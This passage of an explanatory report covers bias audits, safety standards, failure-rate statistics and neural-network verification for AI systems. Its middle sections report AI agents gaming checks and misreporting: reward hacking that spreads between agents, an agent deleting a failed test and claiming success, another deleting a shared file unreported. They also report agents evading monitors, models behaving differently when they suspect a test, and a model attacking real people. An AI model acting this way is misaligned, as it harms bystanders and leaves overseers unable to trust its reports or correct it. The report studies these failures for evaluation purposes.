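The city's rules also set no pass mark. An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.40 meets its duty to audit just as one that publishes 0.95 does, although it may be inviting a discrimination lawsuit. The law covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so an auditor following the city's method could find good ratios for a tool that rejects older applicants. In 2023, a tutoring company settled an EEOC lawsuit alleging that its software rejected women over 55 and men over 60.

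Employers have considerable freedom to decide whether the law applies to them. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces a person's discretion. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in another way. An employer that gives the tool's ranking 40% of the weight and the recruiter's own reading of the CV 60% can conclude that it needs no audit, and hardly anyone outside the company can check those weights.

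*Null Compliance* examined what employers did in practice by having 155 students act as prospective applicants and search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%). The study doesn't conclude from these figures that lawbreaking was widespread, because an employer with nothing on its website may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool isn't covered. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a visitor to the site can't tell which explanation is true.

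Nearly all the audits they found reported impact ratios above 0.8, and they suggest that employers' discretion may explain this. Employers with bad results have every reason to drop the tool, or to decide that the law doesn't cover it, before they publish anything. Most hiring tools may still treat groups about equally by this measure, but the posted audits are weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

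The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the State Comptroller's office published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's team reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential instances, according to RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

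The gap between one and 17 is surprising for a requirement that an inspector can check partly by looking at a website. It suggests that even compliance with a process requirement needs careful checking, though some of the 17 might turn out to be lawful on closer inspection. According to the Comptroller's summary, reprinted by the local news blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular difficulty when an employer neither disclosed its use of AI nor posted an audit. The students had the same problem. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department handled complaints inconsistently, reviewed bias audits inadequately and did little to look for violations unprompted. The department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations.

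An applicant who finds a posted ratio of 0.92 therefore learns that, in some pool of past applicants, the groups compared scored above the median at similar rates. Those applicants possibly applied to other employers, because an employer new to a tool may rely on an audit of other employers' data. A low ratio is useful because it gives the applicant a reason to ask questions, but a high ratio is much less informative.

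### Setting the limit in advance

Standards writers have tried to include measurement at every stage of a system's life. ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), known as TS 12791, covers systems that sort cases into categories or predict a number. This clearly includes the ranking system, which predicts a score for each applicant.

Under "inception", the first stage of a project, TS 12791 deals with acceptance criteria, the results a system must reach before its developer accepts it. This topic comes after identifying the people the system affects, their needs, the sources of data and the link to risk management, and before any design work. In this order, the vendor would set a minimum ratio of, say, 0.85 before anyone has seen what the model achieves. Later clauses cover testing the data and the running system, and evaluating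 the system repeatedly once it is in use, including when outside conditions change.

Fixing the limit early removes the temptation to set it to fit the result. A vendor that has already measured 0.78 is likely to argue for a limit of 0.75. But a limit fixed early can still be a bad one, such as 0.60. And if the vendor chose 0.85 without specifying a sample size, it could still pick whichever of the three tests its system passes.

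The European standards bodies adopted TS 12791 in October 2024 for provisional use, initially for three years. After two years, which have now passed, they are supposed to ask their members whether it can become a full European standard. India has gone further towards judging whether a system is fair. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* describes a 2023 standard from the country's Telecommunication Engineering Centre that sets out how to assess and rate the fairness of AI systems and includes a certification process.

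### When the output is text

All these methods need something to count. If the vendor adds a language model that writes a short summary of each CV for the recruiter, the summaries have no selection rate. They might call a man "decisive" and an equally experienced woman "supportive", or mention one parent's career break and leave out another's. An auditor could count such words, compare the summaries' length, or ask recruiters to rate them, and each method might give a different result. The recruiter's decisions still have a selection rate, but the auditor can't easily tell how much the wording affected it.

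A central difficulty in Roberts and Ziosi's study is that existing bias standards mostly assume a system built for a single classification task. Researchers know a fair amount about reducing bias in such systems, where they can adjust the data, the training or the outputs. Roberts and Ziosi question whether one of these standards, TS 12791, applies to language models. A language model's bias can come from the huge body of text used in training or from the way a user phrases a request. One company's model may also be used in hundreds of other companies' products, so a bias in it can spread to all of them.

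Roberts and Ziosi distinguish "allocative" harms, such as a lost interview, from "representational" harms, such as a stereotype repeated to millions of readers. Discrimination law deals mainly with allocative harms. A four-fifths rule for stereotypes makes little sense, since nobody can say what the right rate would be.

Their interviewees generally thought that international standards could help make language models fairer, but several shared Davis and Schmidt's doubt that standards bodies are equipped to settle questions of value. An ISO standard also takes 18 to 36 months to write, and developers update their models far more often than that. Interviewees warned that a certificate for a language model might lose its value soon after it was issued.

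Roberts and Ziosi conclude that bodies such as ISO should standardise well-established matters, mainly procedures and management, and leave detailed tests to faster organisations such as industry consortia and government AI safety institutes. This division is sensible, but whoever writes a detailed test still has to make the difficult choice of what counts as bias, and an industry consortium is not obviously better suited to that than a standards committee. The interviews are a better guide to how standards bodies work than to how well any particular test performs, because the researchers deliberately sought a range of opinions and didn't test any models.

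Developers often measure bias with a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts or sentences with a scoring rule. A typical item might check whether the model more readily completes a sentence about a nurse with "she" than with "he". In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2022) compared such metrics for language models and found that many were incompatible with one another. Scores also depended heavily on the testers' choice of sentence templates and words. A vendor with several benchmarks to choose from could therefore often find one that its model passes.

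A benchmark could still be useful if it predicted how a model behaves in practice. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, using word embeddings, an older technique that represents words as lists of numbers. Across hundreds of trained models, they found that no correlation between bias in the embeddings and bias in the finished application held reliably for every task and language.

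Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) found much the same with modern chat models in *Bias in Language Models*. They adapted three standard measures of gender bias about occupations to more realistic tasks, in which the models wrote bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and exercises for people learning English. The standard scores didn't predict the realistic ones. Using the standard tests to pick the least biased model would have identified the least biased one in realistic use about as often as picking at random.

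These studies covered particular biases and models that developers have since replaced, so they don't prove that every benchmark is useless. But they do mean that a vendor can't support a claim about its CV summaries by citing the underlying model's score on a general bias test. The vendor would need something like the paired-CV test, with recruiters deciding from the summaries. That test also produces a selection rate, so it has the same sample-size problems.

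## Can a system be shown to be safe enough?

A shortage of data weakens claims about safety even more, because the failures that matter most are rare. The ranking system makes a decision about every applicant, so a year of use gives an auditor thousands of outcomes to compare. Suppose the same employer buys warehouse robots, each with an AI vision system that should stop the robot when somebody steps in front of it. An auditor might watch a robot stop correctly 500 times in a row, but it could still miss one person in every 1,000, which could mean an injury every week in a busy warehouse.

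Engineering standards don't require that such a robot never hit anyone. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards that cover safety, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". The guide's first edition had "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", and ISO/IEC now treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms. Every product carries some risk, but the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. ISO/IEC therefore advises drafters to avoid the word where it adds nothing, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

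This guide defines harm as injury, or damage to health, property or the environment. A qualified woman who is denied an interview because of her sex has not been harmed under this definition, although the EU AI Act would count the denial as harm.

### Who decides what is tolerable

ISO/IEC ties tolerable risk to "the current values of society", which a manufacturer can't look up. It also depends on factors such as cost-effectiveness and the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable. A standards committee can turn these considerations into limits by assessing the known hazards of a particular product and writing the limits into its standard, which suits products like ladders. Or it can leave the assessment to the manufacturer, as prEN 18228, the draft European standard on AI risk management, does. The tolerable level of risk also needs review from time to time, because an improvement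 that was too expensive ten years ago may be cheap now.

Britain's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), is more specific. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which concerns sites with major accident hazards, classes some risks as unacceptable and others as broadly acceptable. A company may run a risk that falls in between only if it has reduced that risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), HSE suggested setting the upper boundary at an annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, and the lower boundary at 1 in a million for both.

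In a warehouse with 200 workers, an annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for each worker would mean about one death every five years. A company that could cheaply reduce the risk further would break the ALARP rule even if it stayed under the limit. The figures are still useful because they come from a public body that has to defend them, and a vendor can't adjust them to fit its product.

### Safety integrity levels

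IEC 61508 is an international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. It turns tolerable risk into a target for a particular safety function, such as stopping a robot or cutting off its power. The target is a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For a function that a machine needs once a year or less, the level limits the average probability that the function fails when needed. For a function in frequent or constant use, it limits dangerous failures per hour. Each band in the table includes its lower figure and excludes its upper one.

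| Level | Rarely needed: probability of failure on demand | Frequent or constant use: dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 per million hours to 1 per 100,000 hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 per 10 million hours to 1 per million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 per 100 million hours to 1 per 10 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 per billion hours to 1 per 100 million hours |

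According to IEC text that the automation company Omron reproduces in *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, the hazard rate equals the rate of demands multiplied by the probability of failure on demand. Suppose a robot's battery overheats about once every two years and a cut-off switch is meant to disconnect it. If the employer can tolerate one battery fire per robot in 5,000 years, the switch may fail with a probability of at most 0.0002 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500, which falls in SIL 3. The vision system is in constant use, so its target is a failure rate per hour.

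The formula holds only if the protection is adequately independent of the equipment it protects. If the same fault could overheat the battery and disable the switch, the hazard rate is higher than the formula gives.

### The rule of three

Suppose a tester wants to know how often the robot fails to stop for a person. Let p be the unknown probability of failure in one encounter. If encounters are independent and p stays constant, the probability of n correct stops in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with n clean trials, set this probability to 5%:

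(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability after n failure-free trials is about 3/n. If the true probability were higher, n trials without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time.

The auditor's 500 correct stops therefore support a limit of only 0.6%, or one missed person in 167. To support a limit of 1 in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the 3 to about 4.7, so the tester would then need about 4,700 trials to support the same limit. If engineers respond to the failure by retraining the vision system, they have a new system, and strictly speaking the tester must start counting again from zero.

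The rule applies to hours as well as trials. The weakest requirement of SIL 1 for a function in constant use is fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Showing that a function meets it takes 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, or about four months for a hundred robots running day and night. For SIL 3, the same robots would need 34 years. A common target for catastrophic failures in airliners is one per billion hours. Showing that takes about 3 billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340 years for 1,000 machines.

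Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that nobody can run software for long enough to measure failure rates this low. In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If a tester starts with no view about the failure rate, treating every rate as equally likely, and then sees t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). On this assumption, a system that has run for a year without a failure has an even chance of running for a second year without one, and about a 9% chance of running for ten more.

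### Driverless cars

The best-known application of this arithmetic is *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND. The United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

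Even that distance would leave the actual death rate unknown. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Less serious outcomes are much easier to measure because they are more common. About 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. However, a low injury rate predicts a low death rate only if driverless cars have roughly the same mix of minor and fatal crashes as human drivers. The mix would be different if, for example, the cars avoided minor collisions but occasionally failed to detect a lorry.

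The estimate of 275 million miles assumes a constant death rate, independent failures and miles that resemble ordinary driving. A test on sunny suburban roads would be easier than ordinary driving. Developers also update the software many times over such a distance, so the final version will have driven only a fraction of the miles.

Driverless cars entered service before anyone had completed the 275 million miles of test driving. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, announced in July 2025 that its cars had driven 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel, mostly with paying passengers. This driving on public roads provided evidence that no test programme could have gathered beforehand.

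### Evidence from outside the test

The rule of three applies when the tester knows only the test record, but engineers usually know more. If the previous model of the robot stopped correctly 2,000 times and the new one differs only in its paint, another 1,000 trials without a failure are enough to support the 1-in-1,000 limit. If the new one has a different camera, someone has to judge how many of the old trials still count. A mathematical proof about part of the software can also add to the evidence.

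Safer design can reduce the evidence needed to show that a system is safe enough. ISO/IEC ranks inherently safe design first among ways to reduce risk, followed by guards and then warnings to users, because even well-designed guards can fail and people may not follow instructions. A light robot that moves at a slow walking pace can't hurt people badly, so people can reasonably call it safe without a record of 3,000 clean stops by its vision system.

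A second protection also helps. If the robot has a bumper switch as well as a camera, and each fails once in 1,000 encounters, both would fail once in a million, provided their failures are independent. Testing the two parts separately takes about 6,000 trials in total, while testing the combination directly would take 3 million. But independence is hard to establish. Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 versions of a program written separately from the same specification, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A central part of Butler and Finelli's argument is that proving two programs fail independently would itself take an infeasible amount of testing.

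A company can also release a product in stages. The employer might start with five robots and a supervisor beside each, move to 50 after three quiet months, and stop at the first near miss. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards should require something like this for AI when nobody knows the right threshold, with safeguards at each stage and monitoring for early signs of trouble. Staged release works well when harm grows with the number of users and the company can withdraw the product, but badly when one failure could be a disaster or the developer has published the model for anyone to download.

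Littlewood and Strigini considered most of these supplements and doubted that they could support extreme claims, such as one failure per billion hours. The supplements can provide much of the support needed for the more modest target of 1 in 1,000.

### Functional safety standards for AI

This problem already arose for ordinary software under IEC 61508. The standard's failure-rate bands are mainly useful for hardware, where engineers can measure how quickly parts wear out. A software fault is present in every copy of the program and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it. The standard therefore prescribes methods for specifying, writing, reviewing and testing software, and these become stricter as the safety integrity level rises. As a result, much of the evidence for software comes from process requirements, even though the target is a numerical outcome.

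Those methods don't transfer easily to the robot's vision system. A reviewer can trace a line of ordinary code back to the requirement it implements, but can't do the same for one of the millions of numbers a neural network has learned.

ISO and IEC are trying to fill this gap with the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series on functional safety and AI systems, which Portail Qualité listed as under development in July 2026. The series follows a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which sorts uses of AI by how directly they affect a safety function and sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop the first class under existing functional safety standards and justify the second with additional methods, but they don't yet have an adequate set of methods for the third. The new series is meant to add requirements, guidance and worked examples.

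Until it is finished, the robot's maker can take the simpler option of keeping AI out of the safety function. A conventional laser scanner with a certified integrity level can stop the robot whenever anything comes too close, while the AI system only plans the route. The safety claim then rests mostly on the scanner, and the AI can be wrong fairly often without hurting anyone.

### Models with no fixed job

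The maker of a warehouse robot can list most of the ways it might hurt someone, but the developer of a general-purpose model, like those behind popular chatbots, can't, because people may use the model for tasks as different as summarising a contract and interpreting a rash. Companies also increasingly run such models as agents, which carry out long tasks by operating other software. An agent with access to the warehouse's systems could delete the stock records or tell a worker to override a safety guard.

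Bisconti and Galisai accept that the likelihood of a hazard is hard to estimate for a new kind of model. They propose starting from known types of failure, such as misuse of tools, and testing against a regularly updated library of realistic threats. That would catch many problems, but a clean result covers only failures that the tests could have triggered, and the library contains only threats that someone has thought of.

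The rule of three also requires test inputs that resemble real use. A robot maker can come close by filming a few weeks of traffic in several warehouses. A chatbot's mix of requests changes with the news, the school term and the tricks users learn from each other. If a model gives 3,000 acceptable answers to a sample of last spring's questions, the resulting limit of 1 in 1,000 on its failure rate applies only to that spring's mix of questions.

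Some users are also trying to make the model fail. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public contests in which people attempt this for prizes. In the November 2026 contest, reported on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the most resistant model broke its rules in 0.3% of attempts and the least resistant in 11.4%. Even at the 0.3% rate, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three.

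Real attempts are not independent. In that contest 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, about 1,260 each on average, and 2.8% of the attempts worked. If every attempt had the same chance of working, almost anyone who made the average number would have succeeded at least once. But only 1,179 people, about a quarter, ever broke a model. Many probably gave up early, and some were clearly much better than others. A model's failure rate therefore depends heavily on who is attacking it and how long they keep trying.

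Failures can also spread from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with six leading models. Reward hacking means cheating to pass an automated check, for instance by writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A company that tested agents one at a time would badly underestimate how often a team of them cheats. Because agents can influence one another, a run in which none of the 256 agents in a network cheated would not count as 256 independent trials.

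### Is safety a property of the model?

If so much depends on the setting, testing a model on its own may be a mistake, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024). One of their examples is the phishing email, which tricks people into handing over passwords but can have the same text as an ordinary business message. The harm comes from the link and the sender's purpose, and the model that wrote the text has no access to either. They would therefore put more of the defences outside the model, such as in email filters.

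Bisconti and Galisai give an industrial example. An AI system that predicts equipment failures does little by itself. The risk arises from how operators interpret its predictions, how the maintenance schedule changes, and whether people start ignoring the system after repeated false alarms. On this view, an assessor can judge whether the system is safe in a particular factory, but not whether the model inside it is safe by itself.

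Other researchers think some dangers do belong to the model. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) proposes testing each model for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and for any tendency to use them harmfully. If a model can't plan a serious cyberattack, it can't do so in any product. Once developers publish a model for download, they can no longer insist on filters or other defences around it.

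Gray Swan has also measured how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks when they work as agents, using the same 25 scenarios for every model. The results favour the second view. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one case, an agent assigned to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Nobody had asked for anything malicious, so the phishing argument doesn't apply. A difference this large between models in the same situations must come mostly from the models.

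The exact percentages are less certain than the gap. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could easily be above or below that of several neighbours in the ranking. Each variant of a scenario ran five times, but five runs of the same situation are not much better than one for predicting behaviour in a different situation. If the 25 scenarios were a random sample of office tasks, even a model that cheated in none of them could cheat in about 11% of such tasks. A buyer also could not identify the safest model from a single ranking. Faisal notes that Google's newest models, which cheated more than the leaders, were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in documents.

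Tests like these can also miss failures. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, counts cheating with an automated monitor that reads each model's reasoning and actions. Because the monitor may miss some cases, AISI treats its counts as lower bounds. If a monitor catches 80% of cheats, 3,000 runs without a detected cheat support an upper limit of 0.125% on the cheating rate, instead of 0.1%. This correction is small, but it grows quickly if models learn to hide what they do.

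A standard needs a test method that any laboratory can repeat, but if it prints the test questions, developers can train on them. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data. A standards committee could publish the method and keep the questions secret, but someone would have to own the secret set and replace it regularly.

A standard should probably require evidence about both the model and the product that uses it. A model's cheating rate under stated conditions is useful information about one component, like the grip of a car's tyres. A claim that the product is safe also needs evidence about the tools the model can use, the people who check its work and what happens when it fails.

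### When the model suspects a test

A language model can sometimes recognise a test and, unlike a car in a crash test, may behave differently as a result. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

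If a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 96% of trials, then only 120 of 3,000 failure-free trials provide evidence about how it behaves the rest of the time. The upper bound on its failure rate when it does not suspect a test is therefore 3/120, or 2.5%, instead of the 0.1% obtained by counting every trial. Running more trials of the same kind lowers this bound slowly, because only one in 25 provides relevant evidence.

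This is a worst case. A model can consider whether something is a test without concluding that it is, and its suspicion doesn't matter if it behaves the same either way. Developers have said little about the crucial question of how much suspicion changes behaviour. In its own audits, Anthropic found that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored high for test awareness, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. A high score is supposed to mean that the awareness shaped a real choice. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed behaviour or in which direction.

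It is not obvious whether a model behaves better or worse when it believes it is being tested. During an AISI security test in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, and the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. That belief seems to have made its behaviour worse. Such attacks may also happen in real use, because the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought the test was a simulation.

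A clean record from a model that may have recognised the test is weaker evidence of safety than the rule of three implies, though a failure still counts against the system. An assessor could partly correct for this by making tests harder to recognise, or by measuring the model's behaviour with and without cues that it is being tested.

Records of real use avoid much of the problem. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. An agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported the conversion as complete. But such records exist only once agents are in use, and they are less useful for rarer failures. If a search of the same 8,600 sessions found no case of a more serious failure, its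 true rate could still be about one in 2,900.

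## What can mathematical proof verify?

Tests don't establish what a system will do with inputs that nobody tried. A mathematical proof can establish this for every input it covers, even when there are infinitely many. If engineers prove that the robot's vision system recognises the person in every slightly darker version of one photograph, they don't need to run 3,000 trials on those versions.

Proof offers the best chance of showing full compliance with a requirement about behaviour, because the requirement is exact, others can recheck the evidence, and the result stays true until someone changes the system. But people can prove only what they can state precisely, and the properties they have proved so far are much narrower than "safe" or "fair".

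### Stating and proving a robustness property

A neural network turns a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into an output, such as the label "person". The property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular input don't change the label. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, call a network N δ-locally robust at an input x if

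N(x′) = N(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δ

Here ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the input. When x is a photograph of a person in a warehouse aisle and δ is two brightness levels out of 255, the property holds if no combination of changes of up to two levels per pixel alters the label.

A solver tries to prove this by searching for a counterexample, an x′ within the allowed range that gets a different label. If the solver shows that none exists, it has proved the property. If it finds one, the engineers get the exact picture that their network mislabels.

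The search is hard because the units inside the network can create a huge number of cases. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Once a solver fixes which of the two each ReLU does, the whole network becomes a linear formula, and standard methods can quickly find a counterexample or rule one out. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of these behaviors.

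Bounding methods can prove a limit on a network's output without checking each input separately. Suppose a network has an input x between −1 and 1, two units, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x), and an output y = h₁ + h₂. An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is too loose because it allows both units to equal 1 at once, which can't happen. The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, then h₂ is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is at most 0, then h₁ is 0 and y is again at most 1. Together, the two cases prove the limit for all of the infinitely many possible inputs. If the engineer had asked for a limit of 0.9, the search could have returned x = 1 as a counterexample.

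Verifiers for real networks often use more flexible shapes than intervals. One is the zonotope, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes as a centre point and a list of directions in which a point can move independently, up to a limit. To handle large networks, verifiers usually produce results that are "sound but incomplete", according to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). If such a verifier works correctly, it never proves a false claim, but it sometimes fails to prove a true one.

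### Impossible in general, expensive in particular

Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, allows proofs about particular programs, though it leads some people to doubt that AI systems can be verified. It shows that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A fixed ReLU network is also much simpler than an arbitrary program because it performs a fixed number of steps and then stops. Each of its n ReLUs is either on or off, so a solver could work through all 2ⁿ combinations and would eventually finish.

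The practical obstacle is computing time. Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. They showed how to turn any instance of 3-SAT, a well-known logic problem, into a question about a network. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks could therefore be used to quickly solve 3-SAT and thousands of equivalent problems, for which nobody has found a fast general method.

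The test case for the solver Reluplex was a set of 45 experimental networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which can each be active or inactive, giving about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Reluplex avoided checking them all by considering a ReLU's two states separately only when necessary. It proved, for example, that a network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. The time needed depended heavily on the property being proved. At one input, Reluplex proved robustness to changes of up to δ = 0.01 in six seconds, but took four hours for δ = 0.1.

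An AI agent that writes and runs its own code is closer to the arbitrary programs covered by Rice's theorem. A developer can make the number of cases finite again by limiting the agent's steps and memory, but there are still far too many to check. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier that can only query a language model may have to try every input, and the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length. A vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 items. The paper concludes that practical verification needs inputs with a structure that the verifier can describe compactly, such as messages that follow a fixed grammar.

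### What current tools can prove

Research teams compare their verifiers every year on the same problems, with hardware of equal cost and a time limit for each problem. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows its results on six of the 24 problem sets.

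| Task | Parameters in each network | Problems | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Recognising reworded sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Reading traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifying images, small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classifying images, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
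| Classifying images, VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

(Parameters are the numbers that a network learns in training.)

The aircraft problems show how much the tools have improved. When researchers first tried to solve these problems, some runs took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner proved every problem for a network with 138 million parameters but failed on 77 problems for networks almost 2,000 times smaller. Some of the problems for the large network allowed changes to only a single pixel. The small networks are transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, and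 their internal operations are harder to bound than ReLUs. The report adds that the team that set the transformer problems had removed those that simple methods could already prove.

Proofs about actual language models are much more limited. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies its method to GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. It certifies properties of the attention mechanism in individual layers but proves nothing about what the model writes.

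The sentence problems in the table work differently. The goal in each is to determine whether a small network recognises every rewording of, for instance, a user's question about whether they are talking to a robot. A language model turns each rewording into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks every point in a box that contains all those lists. The vendor of the ranking system could use the same method to check the filter that detects hidden instructions in CVs. But many points in such a box don't correspond to any sentence, and an applicant's new trick may fall outside the box.

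Even for images, the ranges are often tiny. Another problem set concerns a robot's camera that moves slightly while viewing an object indoors. The winner proved 93 of the 100 cases, for movements on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. The warehouse robot's camera presumably moves more than that whenever the robot rolls over a joint in the floor.

Each local proof also covers only small changes to one photograph, so researchers report the share of test images for which a network is both correct and provably robust. In results from Ladner and colleagues, one network trained for provable robustness classified 84% of small test pictures correctly, but was provably robust to changes of two brightness levels on only 66%. A similar network classified 57% correctly and was provably robust to changes of up to eight levels on 35%. An auditor could verify such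 a figure for the test images, but would need statistics to extend it to future ones. Katz and colleagues also defined a global version of robustness that covers all inputs, but they could prove it only for small networks.

### Can anyone trust the verifier?

A verifier is software, so it can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition produced at least one wrong result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, on a problem set designed to catch verifiers' mistakes.

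The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT reported that it had proved all 200 transformer problems, far more than the winner's 123. ACT may be much better at these problems, but as Kaulen and colleagues warn, the problem set leaves out most cases that have counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly answered "proved" every time might go unnoticed. As a long-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want every tool to output a proof that others can check. A standard that accepted formal proofs as evidence should require such proofs too.

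Another problem is that many verifiers reason about exact numbers, but computers round at every step, so a network may behave slightly differently from the formula in the proof. For an input near the boundary between two labels, this difference can change which label the network gives. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 pieces of code, from single units to whole networks, with correct verdicts known in advance. Developers can use them to test verifiers on the program that will run rather than on an idealised version.

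### Randomised smoothing

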